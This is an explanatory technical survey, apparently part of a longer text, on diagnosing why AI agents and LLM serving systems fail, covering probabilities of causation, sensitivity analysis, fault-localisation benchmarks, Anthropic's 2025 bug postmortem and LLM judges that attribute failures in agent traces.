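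**Logs and an experiment.** Suppose the shop disconnects the payment tool, gives the agent the current policy for a random sample of late requests, and finds that it tries to issue a refund in 20% of them. For 1,000 requests that makes 200 refunds. The 500 requests that had the current policy all along still account for 50, which leaves 150 for the 500 that had the outdated one. These produced 200 refunds in the log, so at least 50 of the 200 depended on the outdated policy:

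$$PN \ge \frac{0.25 - 0.20}{0.20} = 0.25.$$

The upper limit comes out as $(0.80 - 0.45)/0.20 = 1.75$, which the formula caps at 1.

The experiment also refutes both models, since one predicted 10% and the other 25%. Either the document and the order's age both play a part, or there is another explanation. The range from 0.75 to 1 rested on an assumption that the experiment has shown to be false. Tian and Pearl point out that comparing logged with experimental frequencies tests for confounding, the distortion that a hidden common cause produces.

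The probability of necessity equals its lower limit, 0.25, under the further assumption that the outdated policy never prevents a refund that the current one would have allowed. With a language model, this assumption can fail even though the outdated policy's 60-day limit is more generous than the current 30-day limit. The old document might include a rule about original packaging that the new one dropped, and any change to the context can change which tokens the model samples.

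| What the investigator relies on | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|
| Logs alone | 0 to 1 |
| Logs, no hidden common cause | 0.75 to 1 |
| Logs and experiment | 0.25 to 1 |
| Logs and experiment, outdated policy never prevents a refund | 0.25 |

The experiment would be uninformative without the logs, because it does not show which requests would ordinarily have received the outdated policy. A hidden common cause can conceal an effect as well as imitate one, and Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how combining experimental and observational data can reveal a concealed effect. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients on the drug die, compared with 14 of 1,000 without it, which makes the drug look almost harmless. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users. The trial alone would suggest that the drug caused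 about one in eight deaths among its users. Applying the formula to both sources gives a probability of necessity of exactly 1. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, so everyone who chose it and died would have lived without it.

These figures are all averages over a group of cases. The order in the original complaint was old, having arrived 45 days before the customer wrote, and the probability of necessity among old orders may be lower than 0.25 or much higher. An investigator who knows the order's age should use it, but then needs enough logged and experimental cases with old orders to re-estimate the limits.

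### Uncertainty that more runs do not remove

The experiment's figure of 20% is an estimate. If it comes from 100 runs, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the lower limit on the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.64, even if the log frequencies are exact. With 10,000 runs, the margin shrinks to 0.8 points and the lower limit is between 0.21 and 0.29. With unlimited runs, the lower limit is 0.25. The upper limit is 1 in every case.

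The first kind of uncertainty is sampling uncertainty, and the gap between 0.25 and 1 that remains is identification uncertainty. An incident report that gives only a margin of error leaves out identification uncertainty, which in this example is the larger of the two once the experiment has a few hundred runs. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, give methods for choosing how many logged and experimental cases are needed to estimate each limit precisely. They also warn that the standard bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, fails when two terms in the formula are equal. That would happen here if the experiment found 25%, because the lower limit would be exactly at the point where the formula switches to zero.

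*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the point. Among all the causal models that fit the observed data perfectly, some pair disagrees about the largest share of possible interventions. Any method that learns only from observation must, in the worst case, be wrong about at least half that share. If the two models disagree about 40% of interventions, the method will be wrong about at least 20% of them when the true model is the one its answers match less well. Once every situation that can occur has occurred, more data of the same kind does not lower this minimum.

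Their remedy is to choose an intervention for which the remaining models predict different results, carry it out, discard the models whose predictions were wrong, and repeat until no practical intervention can separate the rest. They tested this on image classifiers trained on pictures of digits whose colour was correlated with their size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited single digits so that colour and size no longer matched, the classifiers' answers differed from the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. Establishing what a classifier was responding to took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

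The guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates. When a classifier bypassed a part that every candidate relied on, the procedure could finish normally but give a wrong answer. Twenty extra, randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these errors. An investigator who had tested only the document model and the age model would have needed the same kind of check.

Even an experiment can leave two causes indistinguishable if it varies the wrong thing. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an example with a four-step chain. The second step retrieves one of two documents at random, and the fourth is a tool call that follows the document 90% of the time. The other two steps have no influence on the outcome. Mahale redraws one step of a finished run and reruns all later steps. Redrawing the first step changes the expected outcome by exactly as much as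 redrawing the retrieval step, because both redraw the retrieval. This equality is algebraic, so more reruns would not separate the two steps.

Reusing the original run's random draws for the later steps solves this, and the useless steps then show an effect of exactly zero. But in about one run in ten, the retrieval also shows zero effect, because its direct influence on the outcome cancels its influence through the tool call. Mahale concludes that a zero effect does not prove a step harmless and that the record should include the random draws.

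### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Often nobody can run the experiment, for instance because the shop may have replaced the search tool since the incident. The investigator can still ask how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used an early form of it in the debate over smoking and lung cancer, when sceptics suggested that something else might cause both.

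Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe the hidden cause by two ratios. The ratio $a$ is how many times more common it is among requests that got the outdated policy than among the others. The ratio $b$ is how many times it multiplies the chance of a refund. Together they can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most

$$B = \frac{a\,b}{a + b - 1}.$$

The observed risk ratio is $0.4/0.1 = 4$, so the true ratio is at least $4/B$. Ding and VanderWeele show that this bound also holds within the group exposed to the suspected cause, so it implies a bound on the probability of necessity, $PN \ge 1 - B/4$.

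| Assumed limit on both $a$ and $b$ | $B$ | Lower limit on $PN$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden common cause) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 7.46 | 4.00 | 0 |

The two ratios can account for the whole association only if at least one of them is 7.46 or more. The age model meets this condition with $a = 4$, since 80% of requests with the outdated policy were for old orders against 20% of the rest, and an unlimited $b$, since newer orders never led to a refund. That pattern is extreme, and if a few manual checks found wrong refunds for newer orders, the age model could no longer account for the whole association.

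The title's "without assumptions" applies to statements of the form "a hidden cause would have to be at least this strong". Claiming that no hidden cause is that strong is an assumption. The experiment that found 20% implies that $B$ is at least 3, so an investigator who had confidently ruled out ratios above 5 would have been wrong.

Other information can narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to use incomplete knowledge of which variables influence which. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends the limits to outcomes measured as amounts, such as the size of a refund. It also lets the analyst vary a single number for how closely the outcomes with and without the cause are related.

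### A probability or a range

Causal confidence can also take the form of a probability for each rival cause, updated by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Let $D$ be the document model and $A$ the age model. After the log,

$$P(D \mid \text{log}) = \frac{P(\text{log} \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(\text{log} \mid D)\,P(D) + P(\text{log} \mid A)\,P(A)}.$$

Because the models are observationally equivalent, $P(\text{log} \mid D) = P(\text{log} \mid A)$. If these are the only two candidates, the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule and $P(D \mid \text{log}) = P(D)$. An engineer who was 90% confident in the document explanation at the start is still 90% confident after a thousand entries, and a colleague who started at 50% is still at 50%. If the engineer then writes "90% likely, based on 1,000 logged requests" in the report, "based on 1,000 logged requests" is misleading because the requests didn't change the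 estimate.

The experiment's 20 refunds in 100 runs are about 42 times as probable under the age model as under the document model, so the colleague's probability for the age model rises from 50% to 98%, and the engineer's from 10% to 82%. If 1,000 runs produced 200 refunds, both would be practically certain of the age model, and both would be wrong. The age model predicts about 250 refunds and implies a probability of necessity of zero, while the data imply roughly 0.25 or more. Bayes' rule compares only the candidates it is given, so it can favor a false model when the alternative fits the data even worse.

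Adding models in which both factors matter would fix that error, but the prior would still decide part of the answer. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that with enough data, the evidence determines only the range of possible values, and the prior determines how probability is spread within it. In the refund case, someone who considers all values from 0.25 to 1 equally plausible would report an average of about 0.63. Someone who thinks the outdated policy almost never prevents a refund would report a value close to 0.25, and more runs of the same kind would not make the two estimates converge.

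A range shows this disagreement openly and is the better way to report what the data support, but it is often too wide to settle the question people care about. A range of 0.25 to 1 does not tell a court whether the document was more likely than not to blame. The shop may not need that answer, because if updating the document index takes an afternoon, knowing that the outdated policy was behind at least a quarter of these refunds is reason enough to do it. Where a decision requires a single probability, the report should also give the prior, so that readers with a different prior can recalculate the result.

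### Ranking causal paths

Root-cause analysis software usually has to rank possible causes, which is difficult when each cause's probability is given as a range. In *Probabilities of Causation and Root Cause Analysis with Quasi-Markovian Models*, Laurentino, Cozman and colleagues (2025) rank whole causal paths, such as a new deployment that causes a memory leak that causes a crash. Their program starts at the failure and works upstream through a causal diagram. At each component, it calculates bounds on a probability of causation, reduces them to one number, and stops following a branch when that number changes abruptly. A path's score is the sum of its numbers, with extra weight for the component at the start.

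They tested this on three invented models of online services, with ten failure scenarios in total. Ranking by the probability of necessity found the right starting point in nine. Ranking by the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that the cause would have produced the failure where neither had occurred, found it in six. The one scenario that ranking by necessity got wrong began with a surge in traffic, which was the hidden common cause in that model. The program searches only recorded variables, so it could not identify the surge and selected the service crash instead.

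Reducing each range to one number also hides how much the ranking depends on which number is used. Suppose the document has a range of 0.25 to 1 and the summary has a range of 0.4 to 0.5. The summary ranks higher by lower limit, but the document ranks higher by upper limit or midpoint. Because the ranges overlap, the evidence is not enough to rank the two. The method also assumes the causal diagram is known, but engineers tracing faults between services often know only part of it.

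### Causes that combine or back each other up

The probability of necessity evaluates one possible cause at a time, so it can be badly misleading when several things failed together. Suppose the outdated policy and the faulty summary that dropped the 30-day rule were both present when the refund went out.

| How the faults work together | $PN$ of the policy | $PN$ of the summary | $PN$ of both as a pair |
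|---|---|---|---|
| The refund needs both faults | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either fault is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A failure can have two root causes such that correcting either one alone would have changed nothing. Testing one fault at a time then wrongly rules out both. In a similar puzzle from philosophy, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) takes such cases as compelling evidence that something can cause an event even though the event would have happened without it. When a single correction has no effect, investigators should test faults in pairs. Shah uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit among steps that interact.

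Tracing causes backwards one link at a time can also mislead. *Probability of Root Cause* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a backup cause. A failure happens if either of two faults is present, and the second fault appears exactly when the first is absent. The first fault determines whether the second occurs, and the second can produce the failure, but the failure happens whether or not the first is present.

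Lu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, scores based on necessity favour the cause nearest to the failure. If the outdated policy can lead to a refund only through the agent's decision, the decision will always score at least as high as the policy. Such scores are a poor guide to repairs when the decision was a reasonable response to a bad document. Lu and colleagues therefore define a root cause as a factor that affects the outcome but does not transmit the effect of anything further upstream. Their formula gives a single probability for this instead of a range, but it assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no cause ever prevents the failure, and neither assumption can be confirmed from logs.

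Long chains weaken an explanation too. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, show that the first event in a chain may be unlikely to lead to the last even when each step is likely to lead to the next. If each of ten steps leads to the next 80% of the time, the first event leads to the final outcome only about 11% of the time. They would count every point where something unexpected happened as a root cause. In one of their examples, an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance starts a chain, and a later link also has a one-in-a-thousand chance, so they name both. Similarly, if the agent retrieved an outdated policy and later misread a delivery date, and each of these was rare, an incident report should name both.

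## Finding faults in the infrastructure that serves the model

The refund may also have gone out because of a fault on the machines that run the model. Operators of such machines collect metrics (numbers such as processor use, sampled every few seconds), logs (messages that programs write as they work) and request traces (records of which program called which, and how long each call took). Many tools search this data for the origin of a fault. Engineers designed most of these tools for microservices, applications made of many small programs that call one another over a network.

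### From an alarm to a suspect

These programs typically detect an anomaly, work out how the parts of the system depend on one another, and score each part by how likely it is to have caused the anomaly.

The simplest way to detect an anomaly is to compare a reading with normal operation. If a metric has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ordinary days, a new reading $x$ gets the score

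$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a machine's processor use is normally 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A reading of 70% gives $z = 6$. Some methods simply identify the part with the largest score as the root cause. That may be the wrong part, because a fault can disturb dependent parts more than the part where it began.

Other methods use a dependency graph, in which an arrow means that one part can affect another. Engineers can draw the graph from request traces or their own knowledge, or an algorithm can infer it from metrics recorded before the failure. A common way to score the parts is a random walk, which starts at the part that raised the alarm and moves repeatedly to a neighbouring part, favouring those with abnormal metrics. The part visited most often ranks as the most likely cause. *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) notes that graph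 methods sometimes identify the wrong part as the cause when the graph is sparse or changing, and that purely statistical methods often mistake a change in workload for a fault.

A trace shows where a request stopped, which may not be where the problem began. *Causal AI-based Root Cause Identification* (Jha, Rahane and colleagues, 2025), a paper from IBM, describes a request that failed because a database had no free connections. The database's limit of 70 connections was correct, but the application server had locked up and used all of them.

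The main example shows when request outcomes can identify a fault. Program A runs as two copies, one on machine 1 and one on machine 2. Program B runs on machine 2 and program C on machine 1. A request succeeds only if every program and machine it needs is working.

| What has failed | A on machine 1 calls B | A on machine 1 calls C | A on machine 2 calls C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Fails | Fails | Fails |
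| Machine 1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Machine 2 | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Program B | Fails | Works | Works |
| Program C | Works | Fails | Fails |

A failure of program A looks the same as a failure of machine 1, but two extra probes would tell them apart. If machine 1 answers a ping but program A fails a health check, the fault is in program A. Without the probes, an operator has to rely on prior knowledge, for example that a recently updated program is more likely to fail than a cloud machine. B and C failing at the same time would also produce this pattern, but Jha and colleagues prefer the explanation with the fewest faults because simultaneous independent failures are rare.

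The root cause an investigator identifies also depends on how much of the system they can see. In another of IBM's examples, engineers who can see only an online shop's own system blame the payment gateway, but the fault is in a program behind it that checks balances. A shop that rents its model is in the same position, because any fault on the provider's servers looks like a fault in "the model". IBM's tool reports low confidence when too little of the system is visible.

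### Slow answers and silent faults

Methods built for web services usually assume that normal response times are fairly stable, but a language model's response time depends heavily on how much it writes. *LLMRCA* (Tan, He and colleagues) measured a correlation of 0.962 between response time and the number of tokens generated in a question-answering application. A long answer may normally take four seconds, while a short answer that should take two may also take four because other programs are competing for the processor. The response time alone does not show which request had a problem.

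Servers batch requests from many users, so a trace of one request leaves out much of what affected its speed. When a large model runs across several GPUs, those GPUs may exchange data over direct links that ordinary tracing does not record.

Silent faults, which lower the quality of answers without raising an error, are a bigger problem for anyone investigating a wrong answer. For example, an outdated refund policy would not show up on any processor or memory chart. Tan and colleagues cite a manual review of 100 open-source applications built on language models, which found 552 faults, 46.9% of them directly related to response quality.

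### A test of 24 methods

Scheinert and colleagues tested existing methods on a small cluster that served four copies of Falcon-H1-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, each with its own GPU. A load generator sent five questions per second. The researchers then disturbed one of three worker containers, which each ran a copy of the model, for a minute at a time. They used four faults:

- 16 threads competing for the processor
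- a memory leak of 8 gigabytes
- a one-second delay on incoming network traffic
- a cut in the GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts

They injected each fault ten times into each worker, 120 injections in all. Each method received the time the fault began and data from the five minutes before the fault and the minute during it, so the test did not cover detection. The method then ranked six candidates: the three workers, the head container that coordinates them and runs the fourth copy, the gateway that receives requests, and a management program.

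Of the 24 methods, 20 used metrics, two used traces, and two combined metrics, logs and traces. One of the 20 was a random-guess baseline. The table gives the share of faults for which a method's first choice was right.

| Method | Data | Processor | Memory | Network | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| NSigma | Metrics | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
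| CIRCA | Metrics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| RCD | Metrics | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| BARO | Metrics | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| MM-BARO | All three | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| PDiagnose | All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TraceRCA | Traces | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MicroRank | Traces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

NSigma, which looks only for metrics that have moved many standard deviations, does better in these figures than methods combining several sources, although the paper's abstract concludes that the combined methods are the most accurate. MM-BARO, the version of BARO that also uses logs and traces, was no better than BARO on any of the four faults. The test design makes NSigma's success less surprising. An artificial load on one worker's processor raises that worker's processor metric, so a search for the largest jump should find it.

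Small differences in the table mean little, because with 30 injections per fault, the random guess scored between 0.10 and 0.30. Three other methods, which paired different graph-learning algorithms with a random walk, all scored exactly 0.33 on every fault, the same score a method would get by always naming the same worker.

The trace-based methods did worse than guessing because they regularly identified the gateway as the root cause. Requests queue there when a worker slows down, so the symptoms appear in the gateway's timings. In a web application with many layers, a request passes through enough programs for a trace to narrow down the fault, but here each request went through the gateway to a single worker, which processed it in a batch with others. TraceRCA's internal filter also often removed the faulty worker from its list of candidates. Some metric-based methods made the same error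 about the gateway, including NSigma in the cases it got wrong.

No method reliably found the GPU fault, and the best first-choice score was 0.37. The power cut slowed the model's answers, but GPU utilisation and memory use barely changed because the serving software had reserved those resources in advance. The researchers deliberately supplied only general metrics, so the methods lacked the most useful ones, such as the time to first token. The low scores reflect this missing data more than weaknesses in the algorithms.

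Scheinert and colleagues recommend that operators record processor, memory and GPU metrics together with the state of each container and model-specific measures such as time to first token and total response time. They also recommend labelling the data with the model's name, the process that handled the request and the layout of the deployment. For traces, they suggest tools that monitor network traffic from within the operating system, because serving software changes too quickly for engineers to keep adding tracing code to it.

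Extra metrics can mislead people who do not know how the software works. When one worker ran out of memory and crashed, the number of prompt tokens processed per second rose, because the remaining workers handled larger batches. In another experiment, a program correctly identified a faulty worker and restarted it. The cluster had less capacity during the restart, but the time to first token did not show this, probably because the serving software started timing only when a request left the queue.

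### Adding the text to the graph

LLMRCA, the program that Tan and colleagues developed, adds the content of requests to the usual data. It builds a graph for each request with four kinds of node:

- programs and services, with the time each one took
- system metrics such as processor use and GPU clock speed
- types of log message, with the number of times each appeared
- context, such as the prompt and the retrieved documents, which the program converts into lengths or similarity scores

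To deal with variable response times, LLMRCA predicts how long a request should normally take from its input and output token counts and sorts requests into four speed classes. It then uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and rebuild it. The researchers trained the network on graphs from 1,000 normal requests, so it tends to rebuild unusual values badly. For request $i$ and node $j$, the reconstruction error and its score are

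$$E_{ij} = (x_{ij} - \hat{x}_{ij})^2, \qquad Z_{ij} = \frac{E_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the true value, $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the rebuilt one, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that node's error in normal requests. A final check keeps a suspect only if every node between it and the top of the graph is also abnormal, with a score above 1.

In one example, a faulty template asked for 300 words instead of at most two sentences. The mismatch between the prompt and the expected prompt scored 8.7 and the token count scored 6.2, so LLMRCA correctly ranked the prompt first.

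The researchers injected 42 faults into one question-answering application that used Llama-3-8B. On a mix of 100 questions, LLMRCA ranked the right component first for 65.9% of requests with performance faults, compared with 33.3% for the best of eight older methods. It found the specific cause within the component 61.5% of the time, compared with 19.1% and 11.9% for the two older methods that attempt this. The paper's headline gain of up to 5.1 times is relative to the weaker of these two. Without the speed classes, LLMRCA found the specific cause 49.3% of the time.

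For quality faults, LLMRCA's first choice was right 91.2% of the time, but many of these faults were drastic. To simulate an outdated database, for example, Tan and colleagues replaced the whole document collection with a different one. LLMRCA scores retrieval by the similarity between the question and the retrieved text. An outdated refund policy would probably pass, because it is about as similar to a question about refunds as the current policy is. The researchers acknowledge that their scores cannot assess factual accuracy.

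The graph is called causal, but most of its arrows show which program calls another or which metric belongs to which program, and a language model proposed the arrows between metrics. A high score means that something was unusual for this application. Showing that it caused the failure would still require an intervention.

### Searching a partly known causal graph

A reliable causal graph can greatly reduce the number of checks an investigator needs. In *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures*, Ikram, Lee and colleagues (2025) begin with a single root cause and treat the failure as an intervention that changes how one component behaves.

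The basic check is a marginal invariance test, which compares the distribution of a component's readings before and after the failure. If the distribution has changed, the root cause is that component or something upstream of it. If it has not, the component and everything upstream can be ruled out, provided that effects never cancel each other.

Finding the root cause by checking components one at a time for changes is equivalent to a known puzzle called interactive graph search. A player looks for a hidden target in a network by choosing one point at a time and asking whether a path leads from it to the target. If the arrows of the causal graph are reversed, asking whether a component has changed is the same as asking whether a path leads from it to the root cause.

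If 1,000 components form a chain, a test of the middle one rules out half of them, and about ten tests find the fault. But if one component depends directly on 100 others that do not affect one another, the investigator may have to test nearly all of them. For $n$ components with at most $d$ direct causes each, the number of tests in the worst case grows in proportion to

$$\log_2 n + d\,\log_{1+d} n.$$

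Ikram and colleagues show that an existing search algorithm achieves this, and that no method using only marginal invariance tests can improve on it by more than a constant factor, even with the complete graph.

The search is fragile because each test result rules out many components. If each of ten tests is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. In simulations where the program had the true graph, its accuracy fell sharply as the number of components grew. The search would also miss the second of two independent faults, because a changed reading sends it upstream and rules out everything else.

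A second algorithm allows several root causes and a graph in which some arrows have no known direction. It checks whether each component still responds to its direct causes in the usual way:

$$P_{\text{before}}(X \mid \text{direct causes}) = P_{\text{after}}(X \mid \text{direct causes}).$$

Suppose a web server slows down whenever its database does. If the database develops a fault, the web server's readings change, but its response to a slow database does not, so this check does not flag the web server. When the direction of a causal link is unknown, the algorithm includes every possible direct cause. It needs one check per component and ranks the components by how strongly they violate the equation. It assumes there are no hidden common causes.

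Ikram and colleagues tried the algorithm on four real outages of a production application in 2024. The simplest version ranked the true cause seventh, first, first and fifth. Versions designed to learn the graph in more detail did no better on any outage and missed some causes altogether, because tests involving more variables are unreliable when there is little data from the failure.

The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about results from injected faults. When the researchers overloaded processors in a demonstration shop, BARO identified the faulty program every time. But in three of the four real outages it ranked the true cause ninth, sixth and eighth, and in the fourth it left the true cause out of its top ten. NSigma's high scores also come from injected faults.

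### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three separate bugs that overlapped in time.

| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
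| Where | Mostly Anthropic's own service, with a few cases on Amazon's and Google's | Anthropic's own service | Anthropic's own service |
| What went wrong | Requests went to servers set up for much longer contexts | Improbable tokens became likely, such as Thai characters in English answers | The most probable token sometimes disappeared |
| First fix | 4 September | 2 September | 4 September |

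The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

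The compiler bug had a longer history. Before sampling a token, the serving software finds the most probable candidates. On Google's TPU chips, some of these operations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the candidates. Anthropic noticed the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause.

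The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The failure therefore required both the compiler bug and the removal of the workaround. It was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could trigger it on one request and not on the next. It also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

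Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A rough calculation shows how easily a small fault can go unnoticed. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, and misrouting lowers this to 40% for 0.8% of requests. The average falls by about 0.3 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points for a 1,000-question test. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, the average would have fallen by 6.4 points. The same test could detect that fall if its questions were routed in the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

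Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine many of the ones they needed to reproduce the bugs. Because the symptoms and their frequency differed between platforms, the complaints did not point to any single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

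Specific user reports and patterns across different uses helped to separate the causes. Foreign characters in English answers pointed to a fault in token generation. The clearest evidence of the compiler bug came from Haiku 3.5, which neither of the other two bugs affected. The timing of Sonnet 4's recovery would have been weak evidence, because the first fixes for the other two bugs came only two days apart. Engineers also wrote a short program that reproduced the compiler bug on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

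The evidence was stronger for some models than for others. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it had user reports that were compatible with the bug, and it reversed the change on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic listed Opus 3 on 12 September as affected by one of the issues, but in the postmortem five days later it described an effect on Opus 3 only as possible.

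Anthropic had a similar problem in March and April 2026, this time in the software around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes had each affected different users at different times:

- a lower default setting for how much the model reasons
- a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour
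- a new instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short

Internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated changes made the deletion bug harder to find. Engineers checked the system prompt by removing individual lines and measuring the effect of each. The instruction to keep answers short lowered performance on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had tested that instruction for several weeks before release and found no loss, but it had used a narrower set of evaluations.

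## Language models as diagnosticians and the confidence they state

Anthropic needed weeks to diagnose each of these sets of faults. A developer with hundreds of failed agent runs cannot spend that long on each one. A common shortcut is to give a run's trace to another language model, called a judge, and ask it what went wrong. The judge returns a step and a reason, along with a confidence level if the developer asks for one.

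### How a judge reads a trace

Suppose the trace of the refund run has eight steps. A judge can read it in several ways:

- All at once: the judge receives the whole trace and names the faulty step.
- Step by step: the judge reads the first step, then the second, and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge picks the half of the trace that contains the mistake, then the half of that half, so eight steps take three questions.
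- With tools: the trace stays in files, and the judge searches them and opens the parts it wants.

When the agent retrieves the outdated policy, nothing looks wrong unless the judge has seen the 30-day rule. A judge checking the steps in order may therefore pass over the retrieval and stop at the decision to refund. In a binary search, one wrong answer early permanently rules out the correct step.

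The usual test of a judge is Who&When, a benchmark from 2025 with 184 failed runs. It covers 127 agent systems, because CaptainAgent assembled a new team for each of its 126 runs and Magentic-One produced the other 58. People labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run by reading the trace, but did not check the labels by correcting the step and rerunning the agents. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge names the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step labelled. In the original tests, the best agent accuracy was 53.5% and the best step accuracy was 14.2%.

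*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives step accuracy averaged over the six models. CaptainAgent's runs average about 9 steps and Magentic-One's about 52.

| Method | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Binary search | 25.1% | 8.3% |
| Step by step | 27.7% | 13.5% |
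| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

DCFA, the team's own method, first has the judge list every small mistake in the trace. The judge then draws arrows between steps, keeping only those where it considers the earlier step both necessary and sufficient for the later one. Finally, DCFA picks a suspected root cause from this graph.

In a final stage, another model writes a corrected version of the trace. To test a step, it joins the corrected steps up to that point to the original steps that follow and predicts the answer the run would have reached. This resembles the counterfactual in the definition of the decisive step, but no agent runs again. The joined trace may not make sense, because the original later steps responded to the uncorrected ones. The final stage raised accuracy on the Magentic-One runs by an average of 3.45 percentage points, or two runs out of 58, and increased the time per trace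 from about 32 seconds to 300.

Some judges can also run code. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared three models that could read text only, inspect files with read-only tools, or work in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. GPT-5.2 Codex in a sandbox agreed best with human reviewers, with a kappa of 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The sandbox helped some models more than others. Weaker models too often blamed a defect in the task when the agent was at fault, and they made up plausible defences of the agent's actions.

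### A rule that reads nothing

On some benchmarks, a language model judge can do worse than a rule that always names the last step as the point of failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that this rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of failed runs from their benchmark, SILENT-Bench.

The agents in these runs served simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Most of them failed by giving up before finishing the task, often handing the customer over to a human. No single action ruined such a run, since the agent could still have reached the goal when it stopped. The benchmark has to label a step in each run, so by convention it labels the one where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end.

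Each task has a correct final database, so Naagarajan and Streif could check how often a run had a point of no return, meaning the agent's first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. On failures of this kind, the last-step rule did little better than guessing. The mistaken refund would belong with these failures, because the agent cannot recover the money by acting correctly afterward.

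A GPT-4o judge scored below the rule on all three sets because it tended to name an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up. Another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, scored 41% on the airline set where the rule scored 88%. Its score rose to 85% after the researchers explained that giving up counted as the decisive step, so most of its errors on that set had come from using a different definition of "decisive". On the other airline set, the same explanation raised its score from 5% to 31%, compared with 67% for the rule.

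Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting what a rule of this kind would score:

$$L = \text{Acc}(\text{judge}) - A_{\text{pos}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the highest accuracy possible from always naming the same step, whether the first, the middle or the last. A judge gets no credit for learning only where the labels tend to fall.

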